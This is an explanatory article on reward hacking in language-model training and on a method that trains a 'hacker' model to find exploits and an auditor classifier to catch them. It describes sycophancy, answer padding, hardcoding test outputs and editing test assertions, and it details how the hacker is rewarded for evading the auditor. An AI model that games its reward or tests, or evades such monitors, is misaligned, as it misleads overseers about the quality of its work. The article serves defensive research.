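# Training hacker and auditor models to find reward exploits and gate the reward

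## Reward hacking and the idea of training an opponent to find it

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained to maximise a score raises the score without producing the result its designers wanted it to track. The problem predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. Language models can hack their reward by agreeing with a mistaken user, giving overly long answers, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. One remedy under study is to train a second model, the hacker, to produce such answers on purpose, and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise them. Training then reduces the reward for any answer the auditor flags.

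### From preference pairs to a reward

The usual raw material is a set of preference pairs. An annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of text, so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in strength into a probability of winning. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

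$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

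The language model under training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that turns prompts into responses. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model's distribution of responses, with $\beta$ setting the penalty's strength. In practice, the penalty is applied to each response separately. The formula in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) subtracts $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ from the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response twenty times as likely as it was at the start, that response loses about 0.3 points.

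When a task has a checkable answer, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which may be a test suite, a rule or another language model acting as judge. Reward models and verifiers both produce a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality nobody measures directly.

The policy learns from this number by a policy-gradient method. It writes several responses, and the training algorithm compares each score with an average $b$ and moves the model's parameters in the direction

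$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely. Suppose four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 8. The average is 4, so the update pushes the last response up with a weight of 4 and the others down with weights of 2, 1 and 1. If the response that scored 8 is an excellent answer, learning has gone as it should. If it is a mediocre answer that the reward model happens to overrate, the update is exactly the same. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most popular method of this family, limits how far a single update can go, but it too works from the score alone.

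### What hacking looks like in a training run

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still go wrong here, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike the ones the annotators compared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy drifting into regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the system that trains a hacker and an auditor against each other, defines reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward while true preference falls. A looser definition also includes cases where true quality only stops improving. It fits the measurements better, because in a real run quality can stop improving well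 before it falls.

The clearest recent measurement comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A verifier model judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One pair of runs used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria), and the other used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both fields). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, and training never used the panel's grades.

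Under the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To find out what the policy was learning late in the run, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. By the end, that share had risen from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Many of these criteria were mistakenly credited for mundane reasons, such as the answer meeting only one of two requirements, or touching on the right topic without making the required claim.

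The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark for medical conversations, where the weakly supervised model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its answers in the medical run, meanwhile, grew to about four times their original length. Repeating the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise in unearned credit, so the effect does not seem specific to a small model. The evidence is limited, however, because each configuration ran with only one random seed, and the panel consists of language models whose agreement with human experts is decent but far from perfect.

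The strong verifier did much better. Its reward and the panel's score moved together, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Yet when the three judges compared medical answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78% of prompts; with the rubric, they preferred the trained one on 86%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so the policy had learned to include more, and its answers became less accurate and far less concise. Even a verifier that applied the rubric perfectly would have rewarded these answers. An auditor would therefore have to notice what the criteria leave out as well as catch the verifier's mistakes, and noticing omissions is probably harder.

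### Three exploits

Most of the experiments on hackers and auditors concern a handful of exploits, meaning particular ways of earning an undeserved score. Sycophancy is agreement with a user who is wrong. Length bias is padding, which pays because reward models tend to favour longer answers. Code gaming is passing tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into the program or by altering the tests' assertions. Beigi and colleagues measured all three before and after ordinary PPO training with no defence. For the model Llama-3.1-8B the figures were these:

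| Exploit | Measure | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | share of sycophantic answers under user disagreement | 34.1% | 67.6% |
| Length bias | average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 |
| Code gaming | share of solutions that GPT-4 classified as gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% |

The same training also raised helpfulness from 44.8 to 79.2 and the share of programs that passed held-out tests at the first attempt from 31.6% to 37.1%. Hacking and real learning increased together, which makes the hacking hard to spot from averages over a whole run.

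In their survey, Wang and colleagues class sycophancy and verbosity as surface features that a learned score overvalues, and rewriting tests as interference in the environment that produces the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already drawn a similar distinction between reward gaming, which uses a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Hardcoding an output is gaming, while editing an assertion is closer to tampering and may call for repairing the test environment more than finding a better judge of answers.

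### Why fixed defences leave a gap

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and its record is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that true quality could be measured. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model, but brought no measurable gain in gold reward at that distance. Stopping early would have done about as well. The rubric runs at Scale AI all included a KL penalty, though a small one ($\beta = 0.01$), and the policies still gained reward by exploiting the weak verifier's errors.

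More preference data raises the limit only slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain from training that grows like $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $K$ is the permitted KL distance and $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. By this formula, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand effective comparisons would raise the ceiling by roughly 12%. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, though those too used a gold model instead of people.

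Correcting for a bias requires someone to identify it first, and the correction may still not work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to these methods changed the trade-off between KL distance and quality, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

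None of these measures checks whether a particular high score was earned. A KL penalty penalizes an honest improvement as much as an exploit if both are equally far from what the starting model would have written. A length correction lowers the score of a long answer even when it needed its length. Beigi and colleagues call such defences static, and their main argument for an auditor is that this check is missing. A good enough reward model would do the check itself and make an auditor unnecessary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepts this in principle but calls whether it can work in practice one of the biggest open questions. Even with the strong verifier, the panel judged the credit undeserved for at least 15% of newly credited criteria, which suggests that better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

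Auditors are commonly evaluated by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the auditor ranks a randomly chosen genuine response above a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; at 0.8, the auditor orders four out of five pairs correctly. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so it makes auditors easy to compare. But when exploits are rare, an auditor with a high AUC can still raise most of its alarms on genuine responses, and each false alarm during training reduces the reward for a good response.

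### Where the adversary comes from

The idea of improving a classifier by giving it an opponent owes most to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They trained two networks together. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into imitations of real data, such as images of digits, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two play the game

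$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

in which the discriminator gains by telling real from fake and the generator by preventing it. Their analogy was counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. They also warned that the players must stay in step. A generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse, turning out near-copies of a few fakes.

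At the theoretical optimum of this game, the fakes match the real data and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. This is the goal in image generation, but in reward auditing it would mean that the auditor had failed, with an AUC of 0.5. The hacker's role in reward auditing is to produce training data for the auditor. The auditor is the intended product, so it must still be able to tell the two kinds of response apart after the game ends.

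Two years later, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used the discriminator as a source of reward, training a policy to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations without a reward function. The algorithm collects behaviour from the current policy and updates a discriminator to separate it from the expert's. It then takes a policy-gradient step with the discriminator's output as a penalty, so the policy learns to behave in ways that are harder to distinguish from the expert's. This worked well with few demonstrations on most of the paper's simulated control tasks. The discriminator supplied the entire training signal, whereas an auditor normally corrects an existing reward.

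*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, contains the proposal closest to the present one. It observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and that the contest is lopsided because the reward function is usually static and cannot respond. It suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would search for cases that the learning system rates highly and a human would rate low. The paper gives this suggestion one paragraph and no experiment, and says the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". It is still unclear what that sense is. A small classifier might count as more powerful than a large language model if it has access to something the language model cannot easily control, such as the internal activations of the reward model.

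A developer building such a system for language models can find exploits by training a hacker with reinforcement learning, prompting a capable model to break a test suite, or waiting for the policy itself to start exploiting the reward. A high score isn't enough to label an output as an exploit, because good answers also score highly, so the label has to come from known correct answers, disagreement between models, human judgement or some signal inside the reward model. Once an exploit is labelled, the developer can scale the reward down, subtract a penalty, retrain the reward model on the new examples, or repair the test that let the exploit through.

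## Adversarial Reward Auditing: how the hacker is trained against the auditor

Beigi and colleagues, a team of five from UC Davis, Virginia Tech and Meta, first published Adversarial Reward Auditing in February 2026 and substantially revised it later. Both versions have the same two stages. In stage 1, a hacker and an auditor train against each other. In stage 2, the auditor no longer changes, and its output scales down the reward during an otherwise ordinary policy training run.

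The first version used only Llama-2-7B as its base model. The revision added Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which makes the results less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. It also added two baselines that retrain the reward model without an auditor. Adv-RM finds adversarial examples through disagreement between reward models. RM-FT retrains on examples from the system's own hacker, so comparing it with the full system roughly shows what the auditor contributes beyond those examples.

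The revision also added a filter to the method. Good answers score highly too, so the filter keeps only the hacker outputs that seem to have earned their scores illegitimately. The results on Llama-2-7B after training with the auditor changed little between versions. The share of code solutions that gamed the tests was 19.6% in the first version and 21.8% in the second, and sycophancy went from 38.4% to 39.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but the filter evidently brought no large improvement on that model.

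### Stage 1 step by step

The game involves three networks: a reward model, a hacker and an auditor. The reward model's parameters stay frozen throughout. The hacker starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model that the policy will later start from.

1. The hacker writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response. The same computation also yields the activations of its last hidden layer.
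3. A slowly changing copy of the auditor converts those activations into a probability that the response is genuine.
4. PPO updates the hacker, using a reward that combines the score with that probability.
5. At intervals, the auditor itself trains on a mixture of responses that annotators preferred, labelled genuine, and hacker outputs that passed the filter, labelled exploits.

The reward model is frozen, so a weakness that the hacker finds in stage 1 is still there when the policy starts training against it in stage 2. The hacker and the policy also start from the same initial model, so the policy can probably produce the same exploits as the hacker. A more capable hacker might find more exploits, but the policy might never produce some of them.

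The auditor is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers, with 25 to 50 million parameters, less than 1% of the hacker's size. Its input is the reward model's last hidden layer (4,096 numbers in the original experiments), not the text of a response. The reward model's final layer compresses these activations into a single score. Two responses with the same score can have very different activations, and the auditor uses the information that the score leaves out. Running the auditor takes little extra compute, because the reward model has to compute the activations anyway. However, the auditor can't recover information that the reward model never represented, such as whether a program would pass tests that only run elsewhere.

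### The hacker's objective

The hacker has to score well and avoid detection, and it has to do so without drifting too far from ordinary language. Its objective has one term for each:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda \log A^{*}(h_{x,y})\,\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward, $h_{x,y}$ is the reward model's activations, and $A^{*}$ is the slowly changing copy of the auditor. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evasion counts, and Beigi and colleagues used 0.5. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the middle term is a penalty that grows as the auditor assigns a higher probability to an exploit.

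If a response has a proxy reward of 0.9 and the auditor puts the probability that it is genuine at 0.21, the penalty term is $0.5 \times \ln 0.21 \approx -0.78$, which lowers the hacker's reward to about 0.12. If the auditor's probability is 0.9, the term is only about −0.05 and the reward is about 0.85. PPO will therefore push the hacker strongly towards the second response, even though both have the same proxy reward.

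The logarithm also fixes the tradeoff between reward and evasion, since doubling the auditor's probability always adds about 0.35 points to the hacker's reward, whether the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.45 to 0.9. This helps most when the auditor is catching nearly everything, because a slightly less obvious exploit still gets the hacker a noticeably higher reward.

The last term is a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, which discourages nonsense strings that happen to score well. If training makes a response five times as likely, the response loses about 0.16 points, which would lower the 0.85 above to 0.69. The policy's KL penalty in stage 2 is half as strong, at 0.05, so the policy may be able to move further from the starting model than the hacker did and produce responses the auditor wasn't trained on.

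The hacker can satisfy this objective without cheating, because a genuinely good answer also earns a high proxy reward and a high probability from the auditor. The design relies on exploits being easier to find than good answers, which is plausible for a model of this size on hard questions but less so where the model is already competent. It therefore matters how much of the hacker's output consists of real exploits.

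### Comparing three objectives

Beigi and colleagues tested this by training hackers with different objectives and measuring the verified exploit yield, the share of a hacker's output confirmed as exploits. They compared the logarithmic penalty with both a plain additive term, which uses the auditor's probability without the logarithm, and the gated reward, which the policy will maximise in stage 2. The middle column below shows how much a hacker would gain under each objective by raising the auditor's probability from 0.01 to 0.02. The figures are for a proxy reward of 0.9, a weight of 0.5 and a gate that multiplies the reward by the square of the probability.

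| Hacker's objective, before the KL penalty | Gain from 0.01 to 0.02 | Verified exploit yield |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus weighted log-probability | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Reward plus weighted probability | 0.005 | 0.63 |
| Gated reward | 0.0003 | 0.44 |

The arithmetic suggests why the gated reward does so badly. When the auditor catches a response, the gate shrinks the whole reward, including the part that depends on the reward model. At a probability of 0.01, responses with proxy rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 both end up with almost zero reward, so PPO gets almost no signal to distinguish them. Under the additive term they would still differ by 0.6 points, so the hacker can keep searching for high scores even while the auditor is catching it. Many PPO implementations rescale rewards within a batch, which would magnify small differences, but this helps little once the batch contains a few responses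 that the auditor passes, because their much larger rewards dominate the rescaling.

Gating probably also makes the hacker exploit the reward less. With a squared probability and a proxy reward near 0.9, training should favor giving up to about three and a half times as much reward for the same proportional gain in the auditor's probability as it would under the logarithmic penalty. The safest way to get a high probability is often to write a good answer. A developer wants this behavior from the policy, but it gives the auditor few examples of exploits to learn from.

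At a yield of 0.71, checking didn't confirm 29% of the hacker's outputs as exploits, which is a good reason to have the filter. Yield also doesn't measure variety, so a hacker that repeated one reliable trick on every prompt would have an excellent yield, but the auditor would learn very little from it.

The hacking rates in the first version are a further reason for caution about what the evasion term achieves. The hacker trained on sycophancy gave sycophantic answers 72.4% of the time, and the hacker trained on code gamed 61.3% of problems. Ordinary PPO, with no auditor to evade, produced the same two figures. Either the evasion term had no effect on how often the hacker cheated, or both sets of numbers came from the same runs. The rates therefore can't show that the hacker's exploits were subtler than those a policy trained without an auditor would have found. The later comparison of objectives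 is better evidence that the term matters.

### Why the game is unstable

The hacker's best strategy depends on what the auditor is currently doing, and vice versa, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the right answers are fixed. If the auditor improves too quickly, it gives every hacker output a probability near zero, and the hacker gets little guidance about which exploits come closer to passing. If it improves too slowly, the hacker can settle on one exploit and keep earning reward from it.

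Training can also cycle through the same exploits. Suppose the hacker starts by padding its answers, the auditor learns to detect padding, and the hacker switches to flattery. An auditor that trains only on the latest outputs will learn to detect flattery but may gradually lose its ability to detect padding. The hacker can then go back to padding, and neither model has made lasting progress.

*DACE* (2026), which studies a related problem, suggests that these worries are realistic. In its setting, one language model attacks another's safety rules and the defender learns to resist. The game in theory has an equilibrium at which the defender is safe on every prompt, but *DACE* reports that training tends to get stuck, with the attacker collapsing to a few high-reward strategies and the defender forgetting how to resist earlier attacks. *DACE* measures collapse by sorting attacks into categories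 and dividing the entropy of their distribution, a measure of how evenly they spread, by its maximum. An attacker that used two of eight categories equally would score one third. It measures forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of old attacks. To counter both problems, *DACE* rewards diverse strategies and keeps training the defender on a pool of earlier attacks.

Other groups have had less trouble. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, and describes its large self-play run as "healthy and stable". Later attackers were generally better than early ones at attacking earlier versions of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was accumulating skill rather than cycling through the same strategies. But both players began as strong reasoning models. In Adversarial Reward Auditing,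 a language model with at least seven billion parameters plays against a classifier with at most fifty million, so we have less reason to expect them to stay evenly matched without help.

### Keeping the players in step

The first device is a 200-step warm-up in which the auditor gets one update for every five PPO updates of the hacker. If a step means one hacker update, the auditor gets about forty updates in total. The warm-up is meant to let both players establish initial strategies before the schedule starts to depend on which of them is ahead.

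The 200-step warm-up is probably too short for the hacker to develop much of a strategy. In training curves from the first version, all three kinds of hacking stayed near their starting rates for about 1,500 steps, then began to climb. Code gaming levelled off at roughly 59% around step 4,000, while sycophancy and length bias were still rising. If the warm-up and the training curves count steps the same way, the warm-up ends long before the hacker produces many exploits, so the auditor has to learn most of what it learns about exploits later.

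*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), another system for attacking and defending language models, gives its attacker a bigger head start. It first trains the attacker alone against a frozen defender, then alternates between training the two, freezing one while the other learns. It would be easy to try a similar first phase for the reward hacker, lasting until exploits begin to appear.

After the warm-up, Beigi and colleagues update the auditor only while the hacker is getting past it. They keep a moving average of the auditor's probabilities on recent hacker outputs, train the auditor when the average is above 0.5, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The pauses give the hacker time to find new exploits, which addresses the risk of the auditor getting too far ahead of it.

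The rule's weakness is that it depends on an average. Suppose the hacker finds a new exploit and uses it in 20% of its responses, and the auditor gives those a probability of 0.95 and all the others 0.2. The average is then 0.35, so the auditor doesn't train, even though the new exploit fools it. The exploit earns a high reward, so PPO will make it more common, but under these assumptions it has to reach 40% of the output before the auditor trains. A hacker that had become honest would also push the average above 0.5. The schedule can't distinguish that case from successful evasion, so the filter has to keep honest answers out of the exploit class.

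### Remembering old exploits

The replay buffer is meant to stop the circling. It stores up to 1,000 past hacker outputs and supplies a fixed share of the exploits used to train the auditor; the current hacker supplies the rest. An output enters the buffer only if the filter's score strongly suggests it is an exploit and the auditor still classifies it as genuine. These hard negatives are the most useful examples for further training. The auditor trains most often on the buffered responses it rates most highly, and when the buffer is full, new outputs replace those it now recognises easily.

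Beigi and colleagues describe this as a form of fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's last move will play paper after rock and scissors after paper, and two such players can cycle through the options forever. If each responds to the opponent's whole record instead, the latest move has less influence, and over time both play the three options about equally often, which is the equilibrium. Similarly, an auditor that trains on past as well as present exploits is less likely to forget how to detect padding when flattery appears.

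The resemblance to fictitious play is loose, though. Its guarantee applies to zero-sum games in which both players respond perfectly to the record. The hacker also collects proxy reward and incurs a KL penalty, neither of which is a gain or loss for the auditor, and a few training steps fall far short of a perfect response. The buffer also doesn't keep the whole record, since it holds only about eight training batches of responses and discards exploits the auditor has mastered. If the auditor learned to detect padding early, the buffer could drop the padding examples and the auditor could later forget the skill. The examples would return only if the hacker began to pad again and escaped detection.

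That may be good enough in practice, since the buffer concentrates a small auditor on its current mistakes, and *DACE* independently adopted replay to counter forgetting. *DACE*'s forgetting statistic could easily be applied here by saving the hacker's exploits from an early point in training and measuring how many more of them get past the final auditor than got past the auditor at that point. The buffer does not address the other failure in *DACE*, the collapse to a few strategies, and the hacker's objective does not reward variety. *GPT-Red* found that training one attacker against several defenders improved diversity, which suggests a hacker facing several different auditors might explore more widely.

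Genuine examples and exploits use prompts from the same distribution. Otherwise, the auditor could learn to separate them by topic, for example by associating medical questions with genuine answers, and would look accurate without having learned anything about exploits.

### A slower opponent for the hacker

The hacker doesn't train against the latest auditor. It trains against an averaged copy, which moves only slightly towards the current auditor at each update:

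$$\xi^{*} \leftarrow 0.995\,\xi^{*} + 0.005\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the parameters of the current auditor and $\xi^{*}$ for those of the copy. This is Polyak averaging, a common way of steadying reinforcement learning when the target of learning is itself changing. If the auditor changed suddenly and then stayed the same, the copy would need about 138 updates to cover half the distance. A single auditor update therefore hardly alters the hacker's reward, and the hacker can't profit from a temporary flaw that the next update will remove.

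Because the copy lags behind the current auditor, the hacker can keep earning reward for an exploit that the current auditor already detects. The replay buffer admits only outputs that the current auditor misses, so some of the hacker's outputs during the delay add little new training material. If the copy moves only when the auditor trains, and the auditor trains once per five hacker updates, the copy needs nearly 700 hacker updates to cover half the distance to the current auditor.

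### Settings and cost

| Stage 1 setting | Value | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion weight | 0.5 | the hacker gives up more reward to avoid detection |
| Hacker's KL penalty | 0.1 | the hacker stays closer to the starting model |
| Hacker updates per auditor update in warm-up | 5 | the hacker has longer to adapt to each auditor |
| Warm-up | 200 steps | the confidence rule starts later |
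| Confidence threshold | 0.5 | the auditor trains less often |
| Replay buffer | 1,000 responses | undetected exploits stay available for longer |
| Averaging coefficient | 0.995 | the hacker's opponent changes more slowly |

The evasion weight probably needs the most careful tuning. At zero, the hacker is an ordinary PPO policy, and the auditor sees only exploits that the hacker had no incentive to hide. At 0.5, raising the auditor's probability from 0.21 to 0.9 adds 0.73 points to the hacker's reward, which is comparable to the proxy reward in the example above. At 2, it would add 2.9 points, and the hacker would do best to write whatever the auditor approves of, almost regardless of the proxy reward. The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward model. If scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.5 would make evasion almost irrelevant.

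The update ratio and the buffer size involve similar trade-offs. More hacker updates per auditor update give the hacker time to develop an exploit fully, but it may settle on that exploit before the auditor adapts. A larger buffer retains more past outputs, but some come from a much earlier hacker and may no longer resemble anything the policy would produce.

Beigi and colleagues also varied the size of the auditor, from 5 to 85 million parameters. Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters were weak, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.76. Performance levelled off at an AUC between 0.79 and 0.84, which took about 25 million parameters for length bias, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. Going up to 85 million improved performance by less than 2%. The order makes sense, since length is a fairly superficial property and manipulating a test can be subtle. The plateau suggests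 that something other than the auditor's size eventually limited detection, probably the information in the reward model's activations and the quality of the exploit labels.

Training took about 72 hours on eight 48-gigabyte Nvidia A40 GPUs, or roughly 576 GPU-hours, and the experiments used three random seeds. The auditor accounts for little of this compute. The hacker is the main addition, because a developer must run reinforcement learning on a second full-sized language model before training the policy. A developer who replaces the reward model would probably have to repeat stage 1 as well, since the auditor reads the activations of one particular reward model and there is no reason to expect it to work on another's.

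## How the auditor is trained: labels, exploit score and contrastive loss

The auditor learns from examples labelled as either genuine or exploits. Beigi and colleagues treat responses as genuine if annotators preferred them in the original preference data. The exploit label is harder to assign, because some of the hacker's high-scoring outputs are good answers. The share of good answers is probably largest early in stage 1, before the hacker starts exploiting the reward regularly.

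The filter gives each hacker response an exploit score, which estimates how much of its reward looks unearned. It admits only high-scoring responses to the exploit class, to keep good answers out.

### The exploit score

The score has two parts, and both compare the hacker's response with the preference pair for the same prompt. The first part is the excess proxy reward $G$. If $y_H$ is the hacker's response, $y_w$ the response annotators preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

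$$G = \frac{r(x,y_H) - r(x,y_w)}{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}.$$

The numerator is the hacker's reward lead over the preferred response. The denominator is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, so $G$ expresses the lead as a multiple of that gap. With rewards of 0.95 for the hacker, 0.85 for the preferred response and 0.45 for the rejected one, the lead is 0.10, the gap is 0.40, and $G$ is 0.25.

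A lead over the preferred response is suspicious but proves nothing, since the hacker may have written a better answer. The second part, $C$, addresses this. It measures how well the hacker's response agrees with the preference direction, the direction in the reward model's activations that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one. A value near 1 means that the response gained its reward by changing in the way annotators liked. The full score is

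$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

In the example, a response with $C = 0.2$ has a score of $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, while one with $C = 0.9$ has a score of $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. Both responses earned the same reward, but the first looks more suspicious because its score is eight times as high.

The two parts can diverge because of how a reward model computes its output. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the reward as $w^{\top}h$, where $h$ is the vector of last-layer activations and $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. Any change in $h$ with a positive component along $w$ raises the reward. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a great many changes meet this condition, and the difference between one preferred and one rejected response is only one of them.

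Suppose a reward model simply added two features, correctness and length. The preferred answer beats the rejected one by 0.4 because it is more correct and the same length, so the preference direction points only towards correctness. Two hacker responses each reach a reward of 0.95, one by being even more correct and the other by padding the rejected answer. Both have $G = 0.25$, but the first aligns with the preference direction, so its exploit score is near zero. The padded answer aligns poorly and keeps most or all of its 0.25.

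### Where the score goes wrong

The method's main limit, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score can't detect exploits that lie along the preference direction. In the same toy model, if the preferred answer had won mostly because it was longer, the preference direction would point towards length. The padded answer would then align with it almost perfectly, and its exploit score would be close to zero however bad the answer was.

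This blind spot is a problem because a reward model learns many of its biases from the annotators. If annotators tend to choose longer or more agreeable answers, the preference directions will contain some length and some agreement, and the score will tend to miss padding and flattery on the prompts where they swayed the annotators. The score should work best on weaknesses that the reward model acquired by accident. The finished auditor detected length bias least well, with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.82 for sycophancy and 0.84 for code gaming. The blind spot may be part of the reason, though the difference is small.

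The score can also label a good answer as an exploit. Annotators value several qualities, and a single pair of responses may differ in only one of them. Luo and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the differences between preferred and rejected responses in a large dataset of pairs. The resulting directions captured different preferences. With a small reward model based on Gemma-2B, the best single direction for humour and entertainment chose the better response in 96% of test pairs, against 69% for a conventionally trained reward output. Some qualities also conflicted. The mix of directions that suited scientific rigour correlated negatively (−0.35) with the mix that suited storytelling.

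If annotators preferred one answer because it was friendlier, and the hacker wrote one that was more rigorous, the hacker's answer could have a low $C$ and a high exploit score even if the hacker didn't cheat. A direction pooled from many pairs would depend less on the quirks of one comparison, but it would also be less specific to the prompt, and what counts as an improvement depends on the prompt. Beigi and colleagues chose the single pair, and combining the two might work better.

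When the two responses in a pair have similar rewards, even a well-aligned response can get a high exploit score. If the rejected response in the example had scored 0.80 instead of 0.45, the gap would be 0.05 and $G$ would be 2. A response with an agreement of 0.9 would then have an exploit score of 0.2, the same as the badly aligned response in the original example. The preference direction is also least reliable for these pairs, because the reward model barely distinguished the two responses. A cap on $G$ or a minimum gap would limit the effect of such pairs.

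When the reward model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one, the gap is negative and $G$ is meaningless, so a developer has to drop the pair. Such errors aren't rare. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, conventional single-output reward models had an overall accuracy of 73% (Gemma-2B) and 86% (Llama-3-8B) on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. A reward model will do better on the pairs it trained on, but it will still misrank some.

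The score also misses exploits that don't beat the preferred response. If the hacker pads a bad answer and raises its reward from 0.45 to 0.80, the gain is large and undeserved, but $G$ is negative. The auditor may still recognise such a response later if it resembles more successful padding, but the filter won't select it as a training example.

An alternative is to look for outliers instead of using preference pairs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with a compressed internal space, called InfoRM, and records where the starting model's responses fall in it. It then measures how far each new response lies from their average, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given departure as larger in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. A response is an outlier if a normal distribution would produce a distance that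 large less than, say, 1% of the time. The paper uses the share of outliers to measure how severe the hacking in a training run has become.

An outlier test could catch an exploit along the preference direction if the exploit went far enough. But like a KL penalty, it measures distance from the starting model, which doesn't distinguish excellent answers from exploits. The exploit score is meant to distinguish them, but it requires a preference pair for every prompt.

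### How much the choice of examples matters

Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the exploit examples and measured how well the resulting auditors detected exploits.

| How the exploit examples were chosen | Auditor's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.58 |
| Excess reward $G$ alone | 0.78 |
| Labels verified by task metrics | 0.80 |
| Full exploit score $S$ | 0.82 |

Training on randomly chosen examples produced an auditor barely better than guessing. If those examples were unfiltered hacker outputs, mislabelling alone shouldn't have done so much harm. Even if 29% of the exploit class were good answers, as the best hacker's yield suggests, the auditor would be less confident, but with enough data it would still rank responses in the same order, so its AUC wouldn't change. The low AUC suggests either that many of the random examples came from before the hacker had learned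 to cheat, or that the hacker's honest answers differ from the annotators' preferred ones in ways that mislead the auditor.

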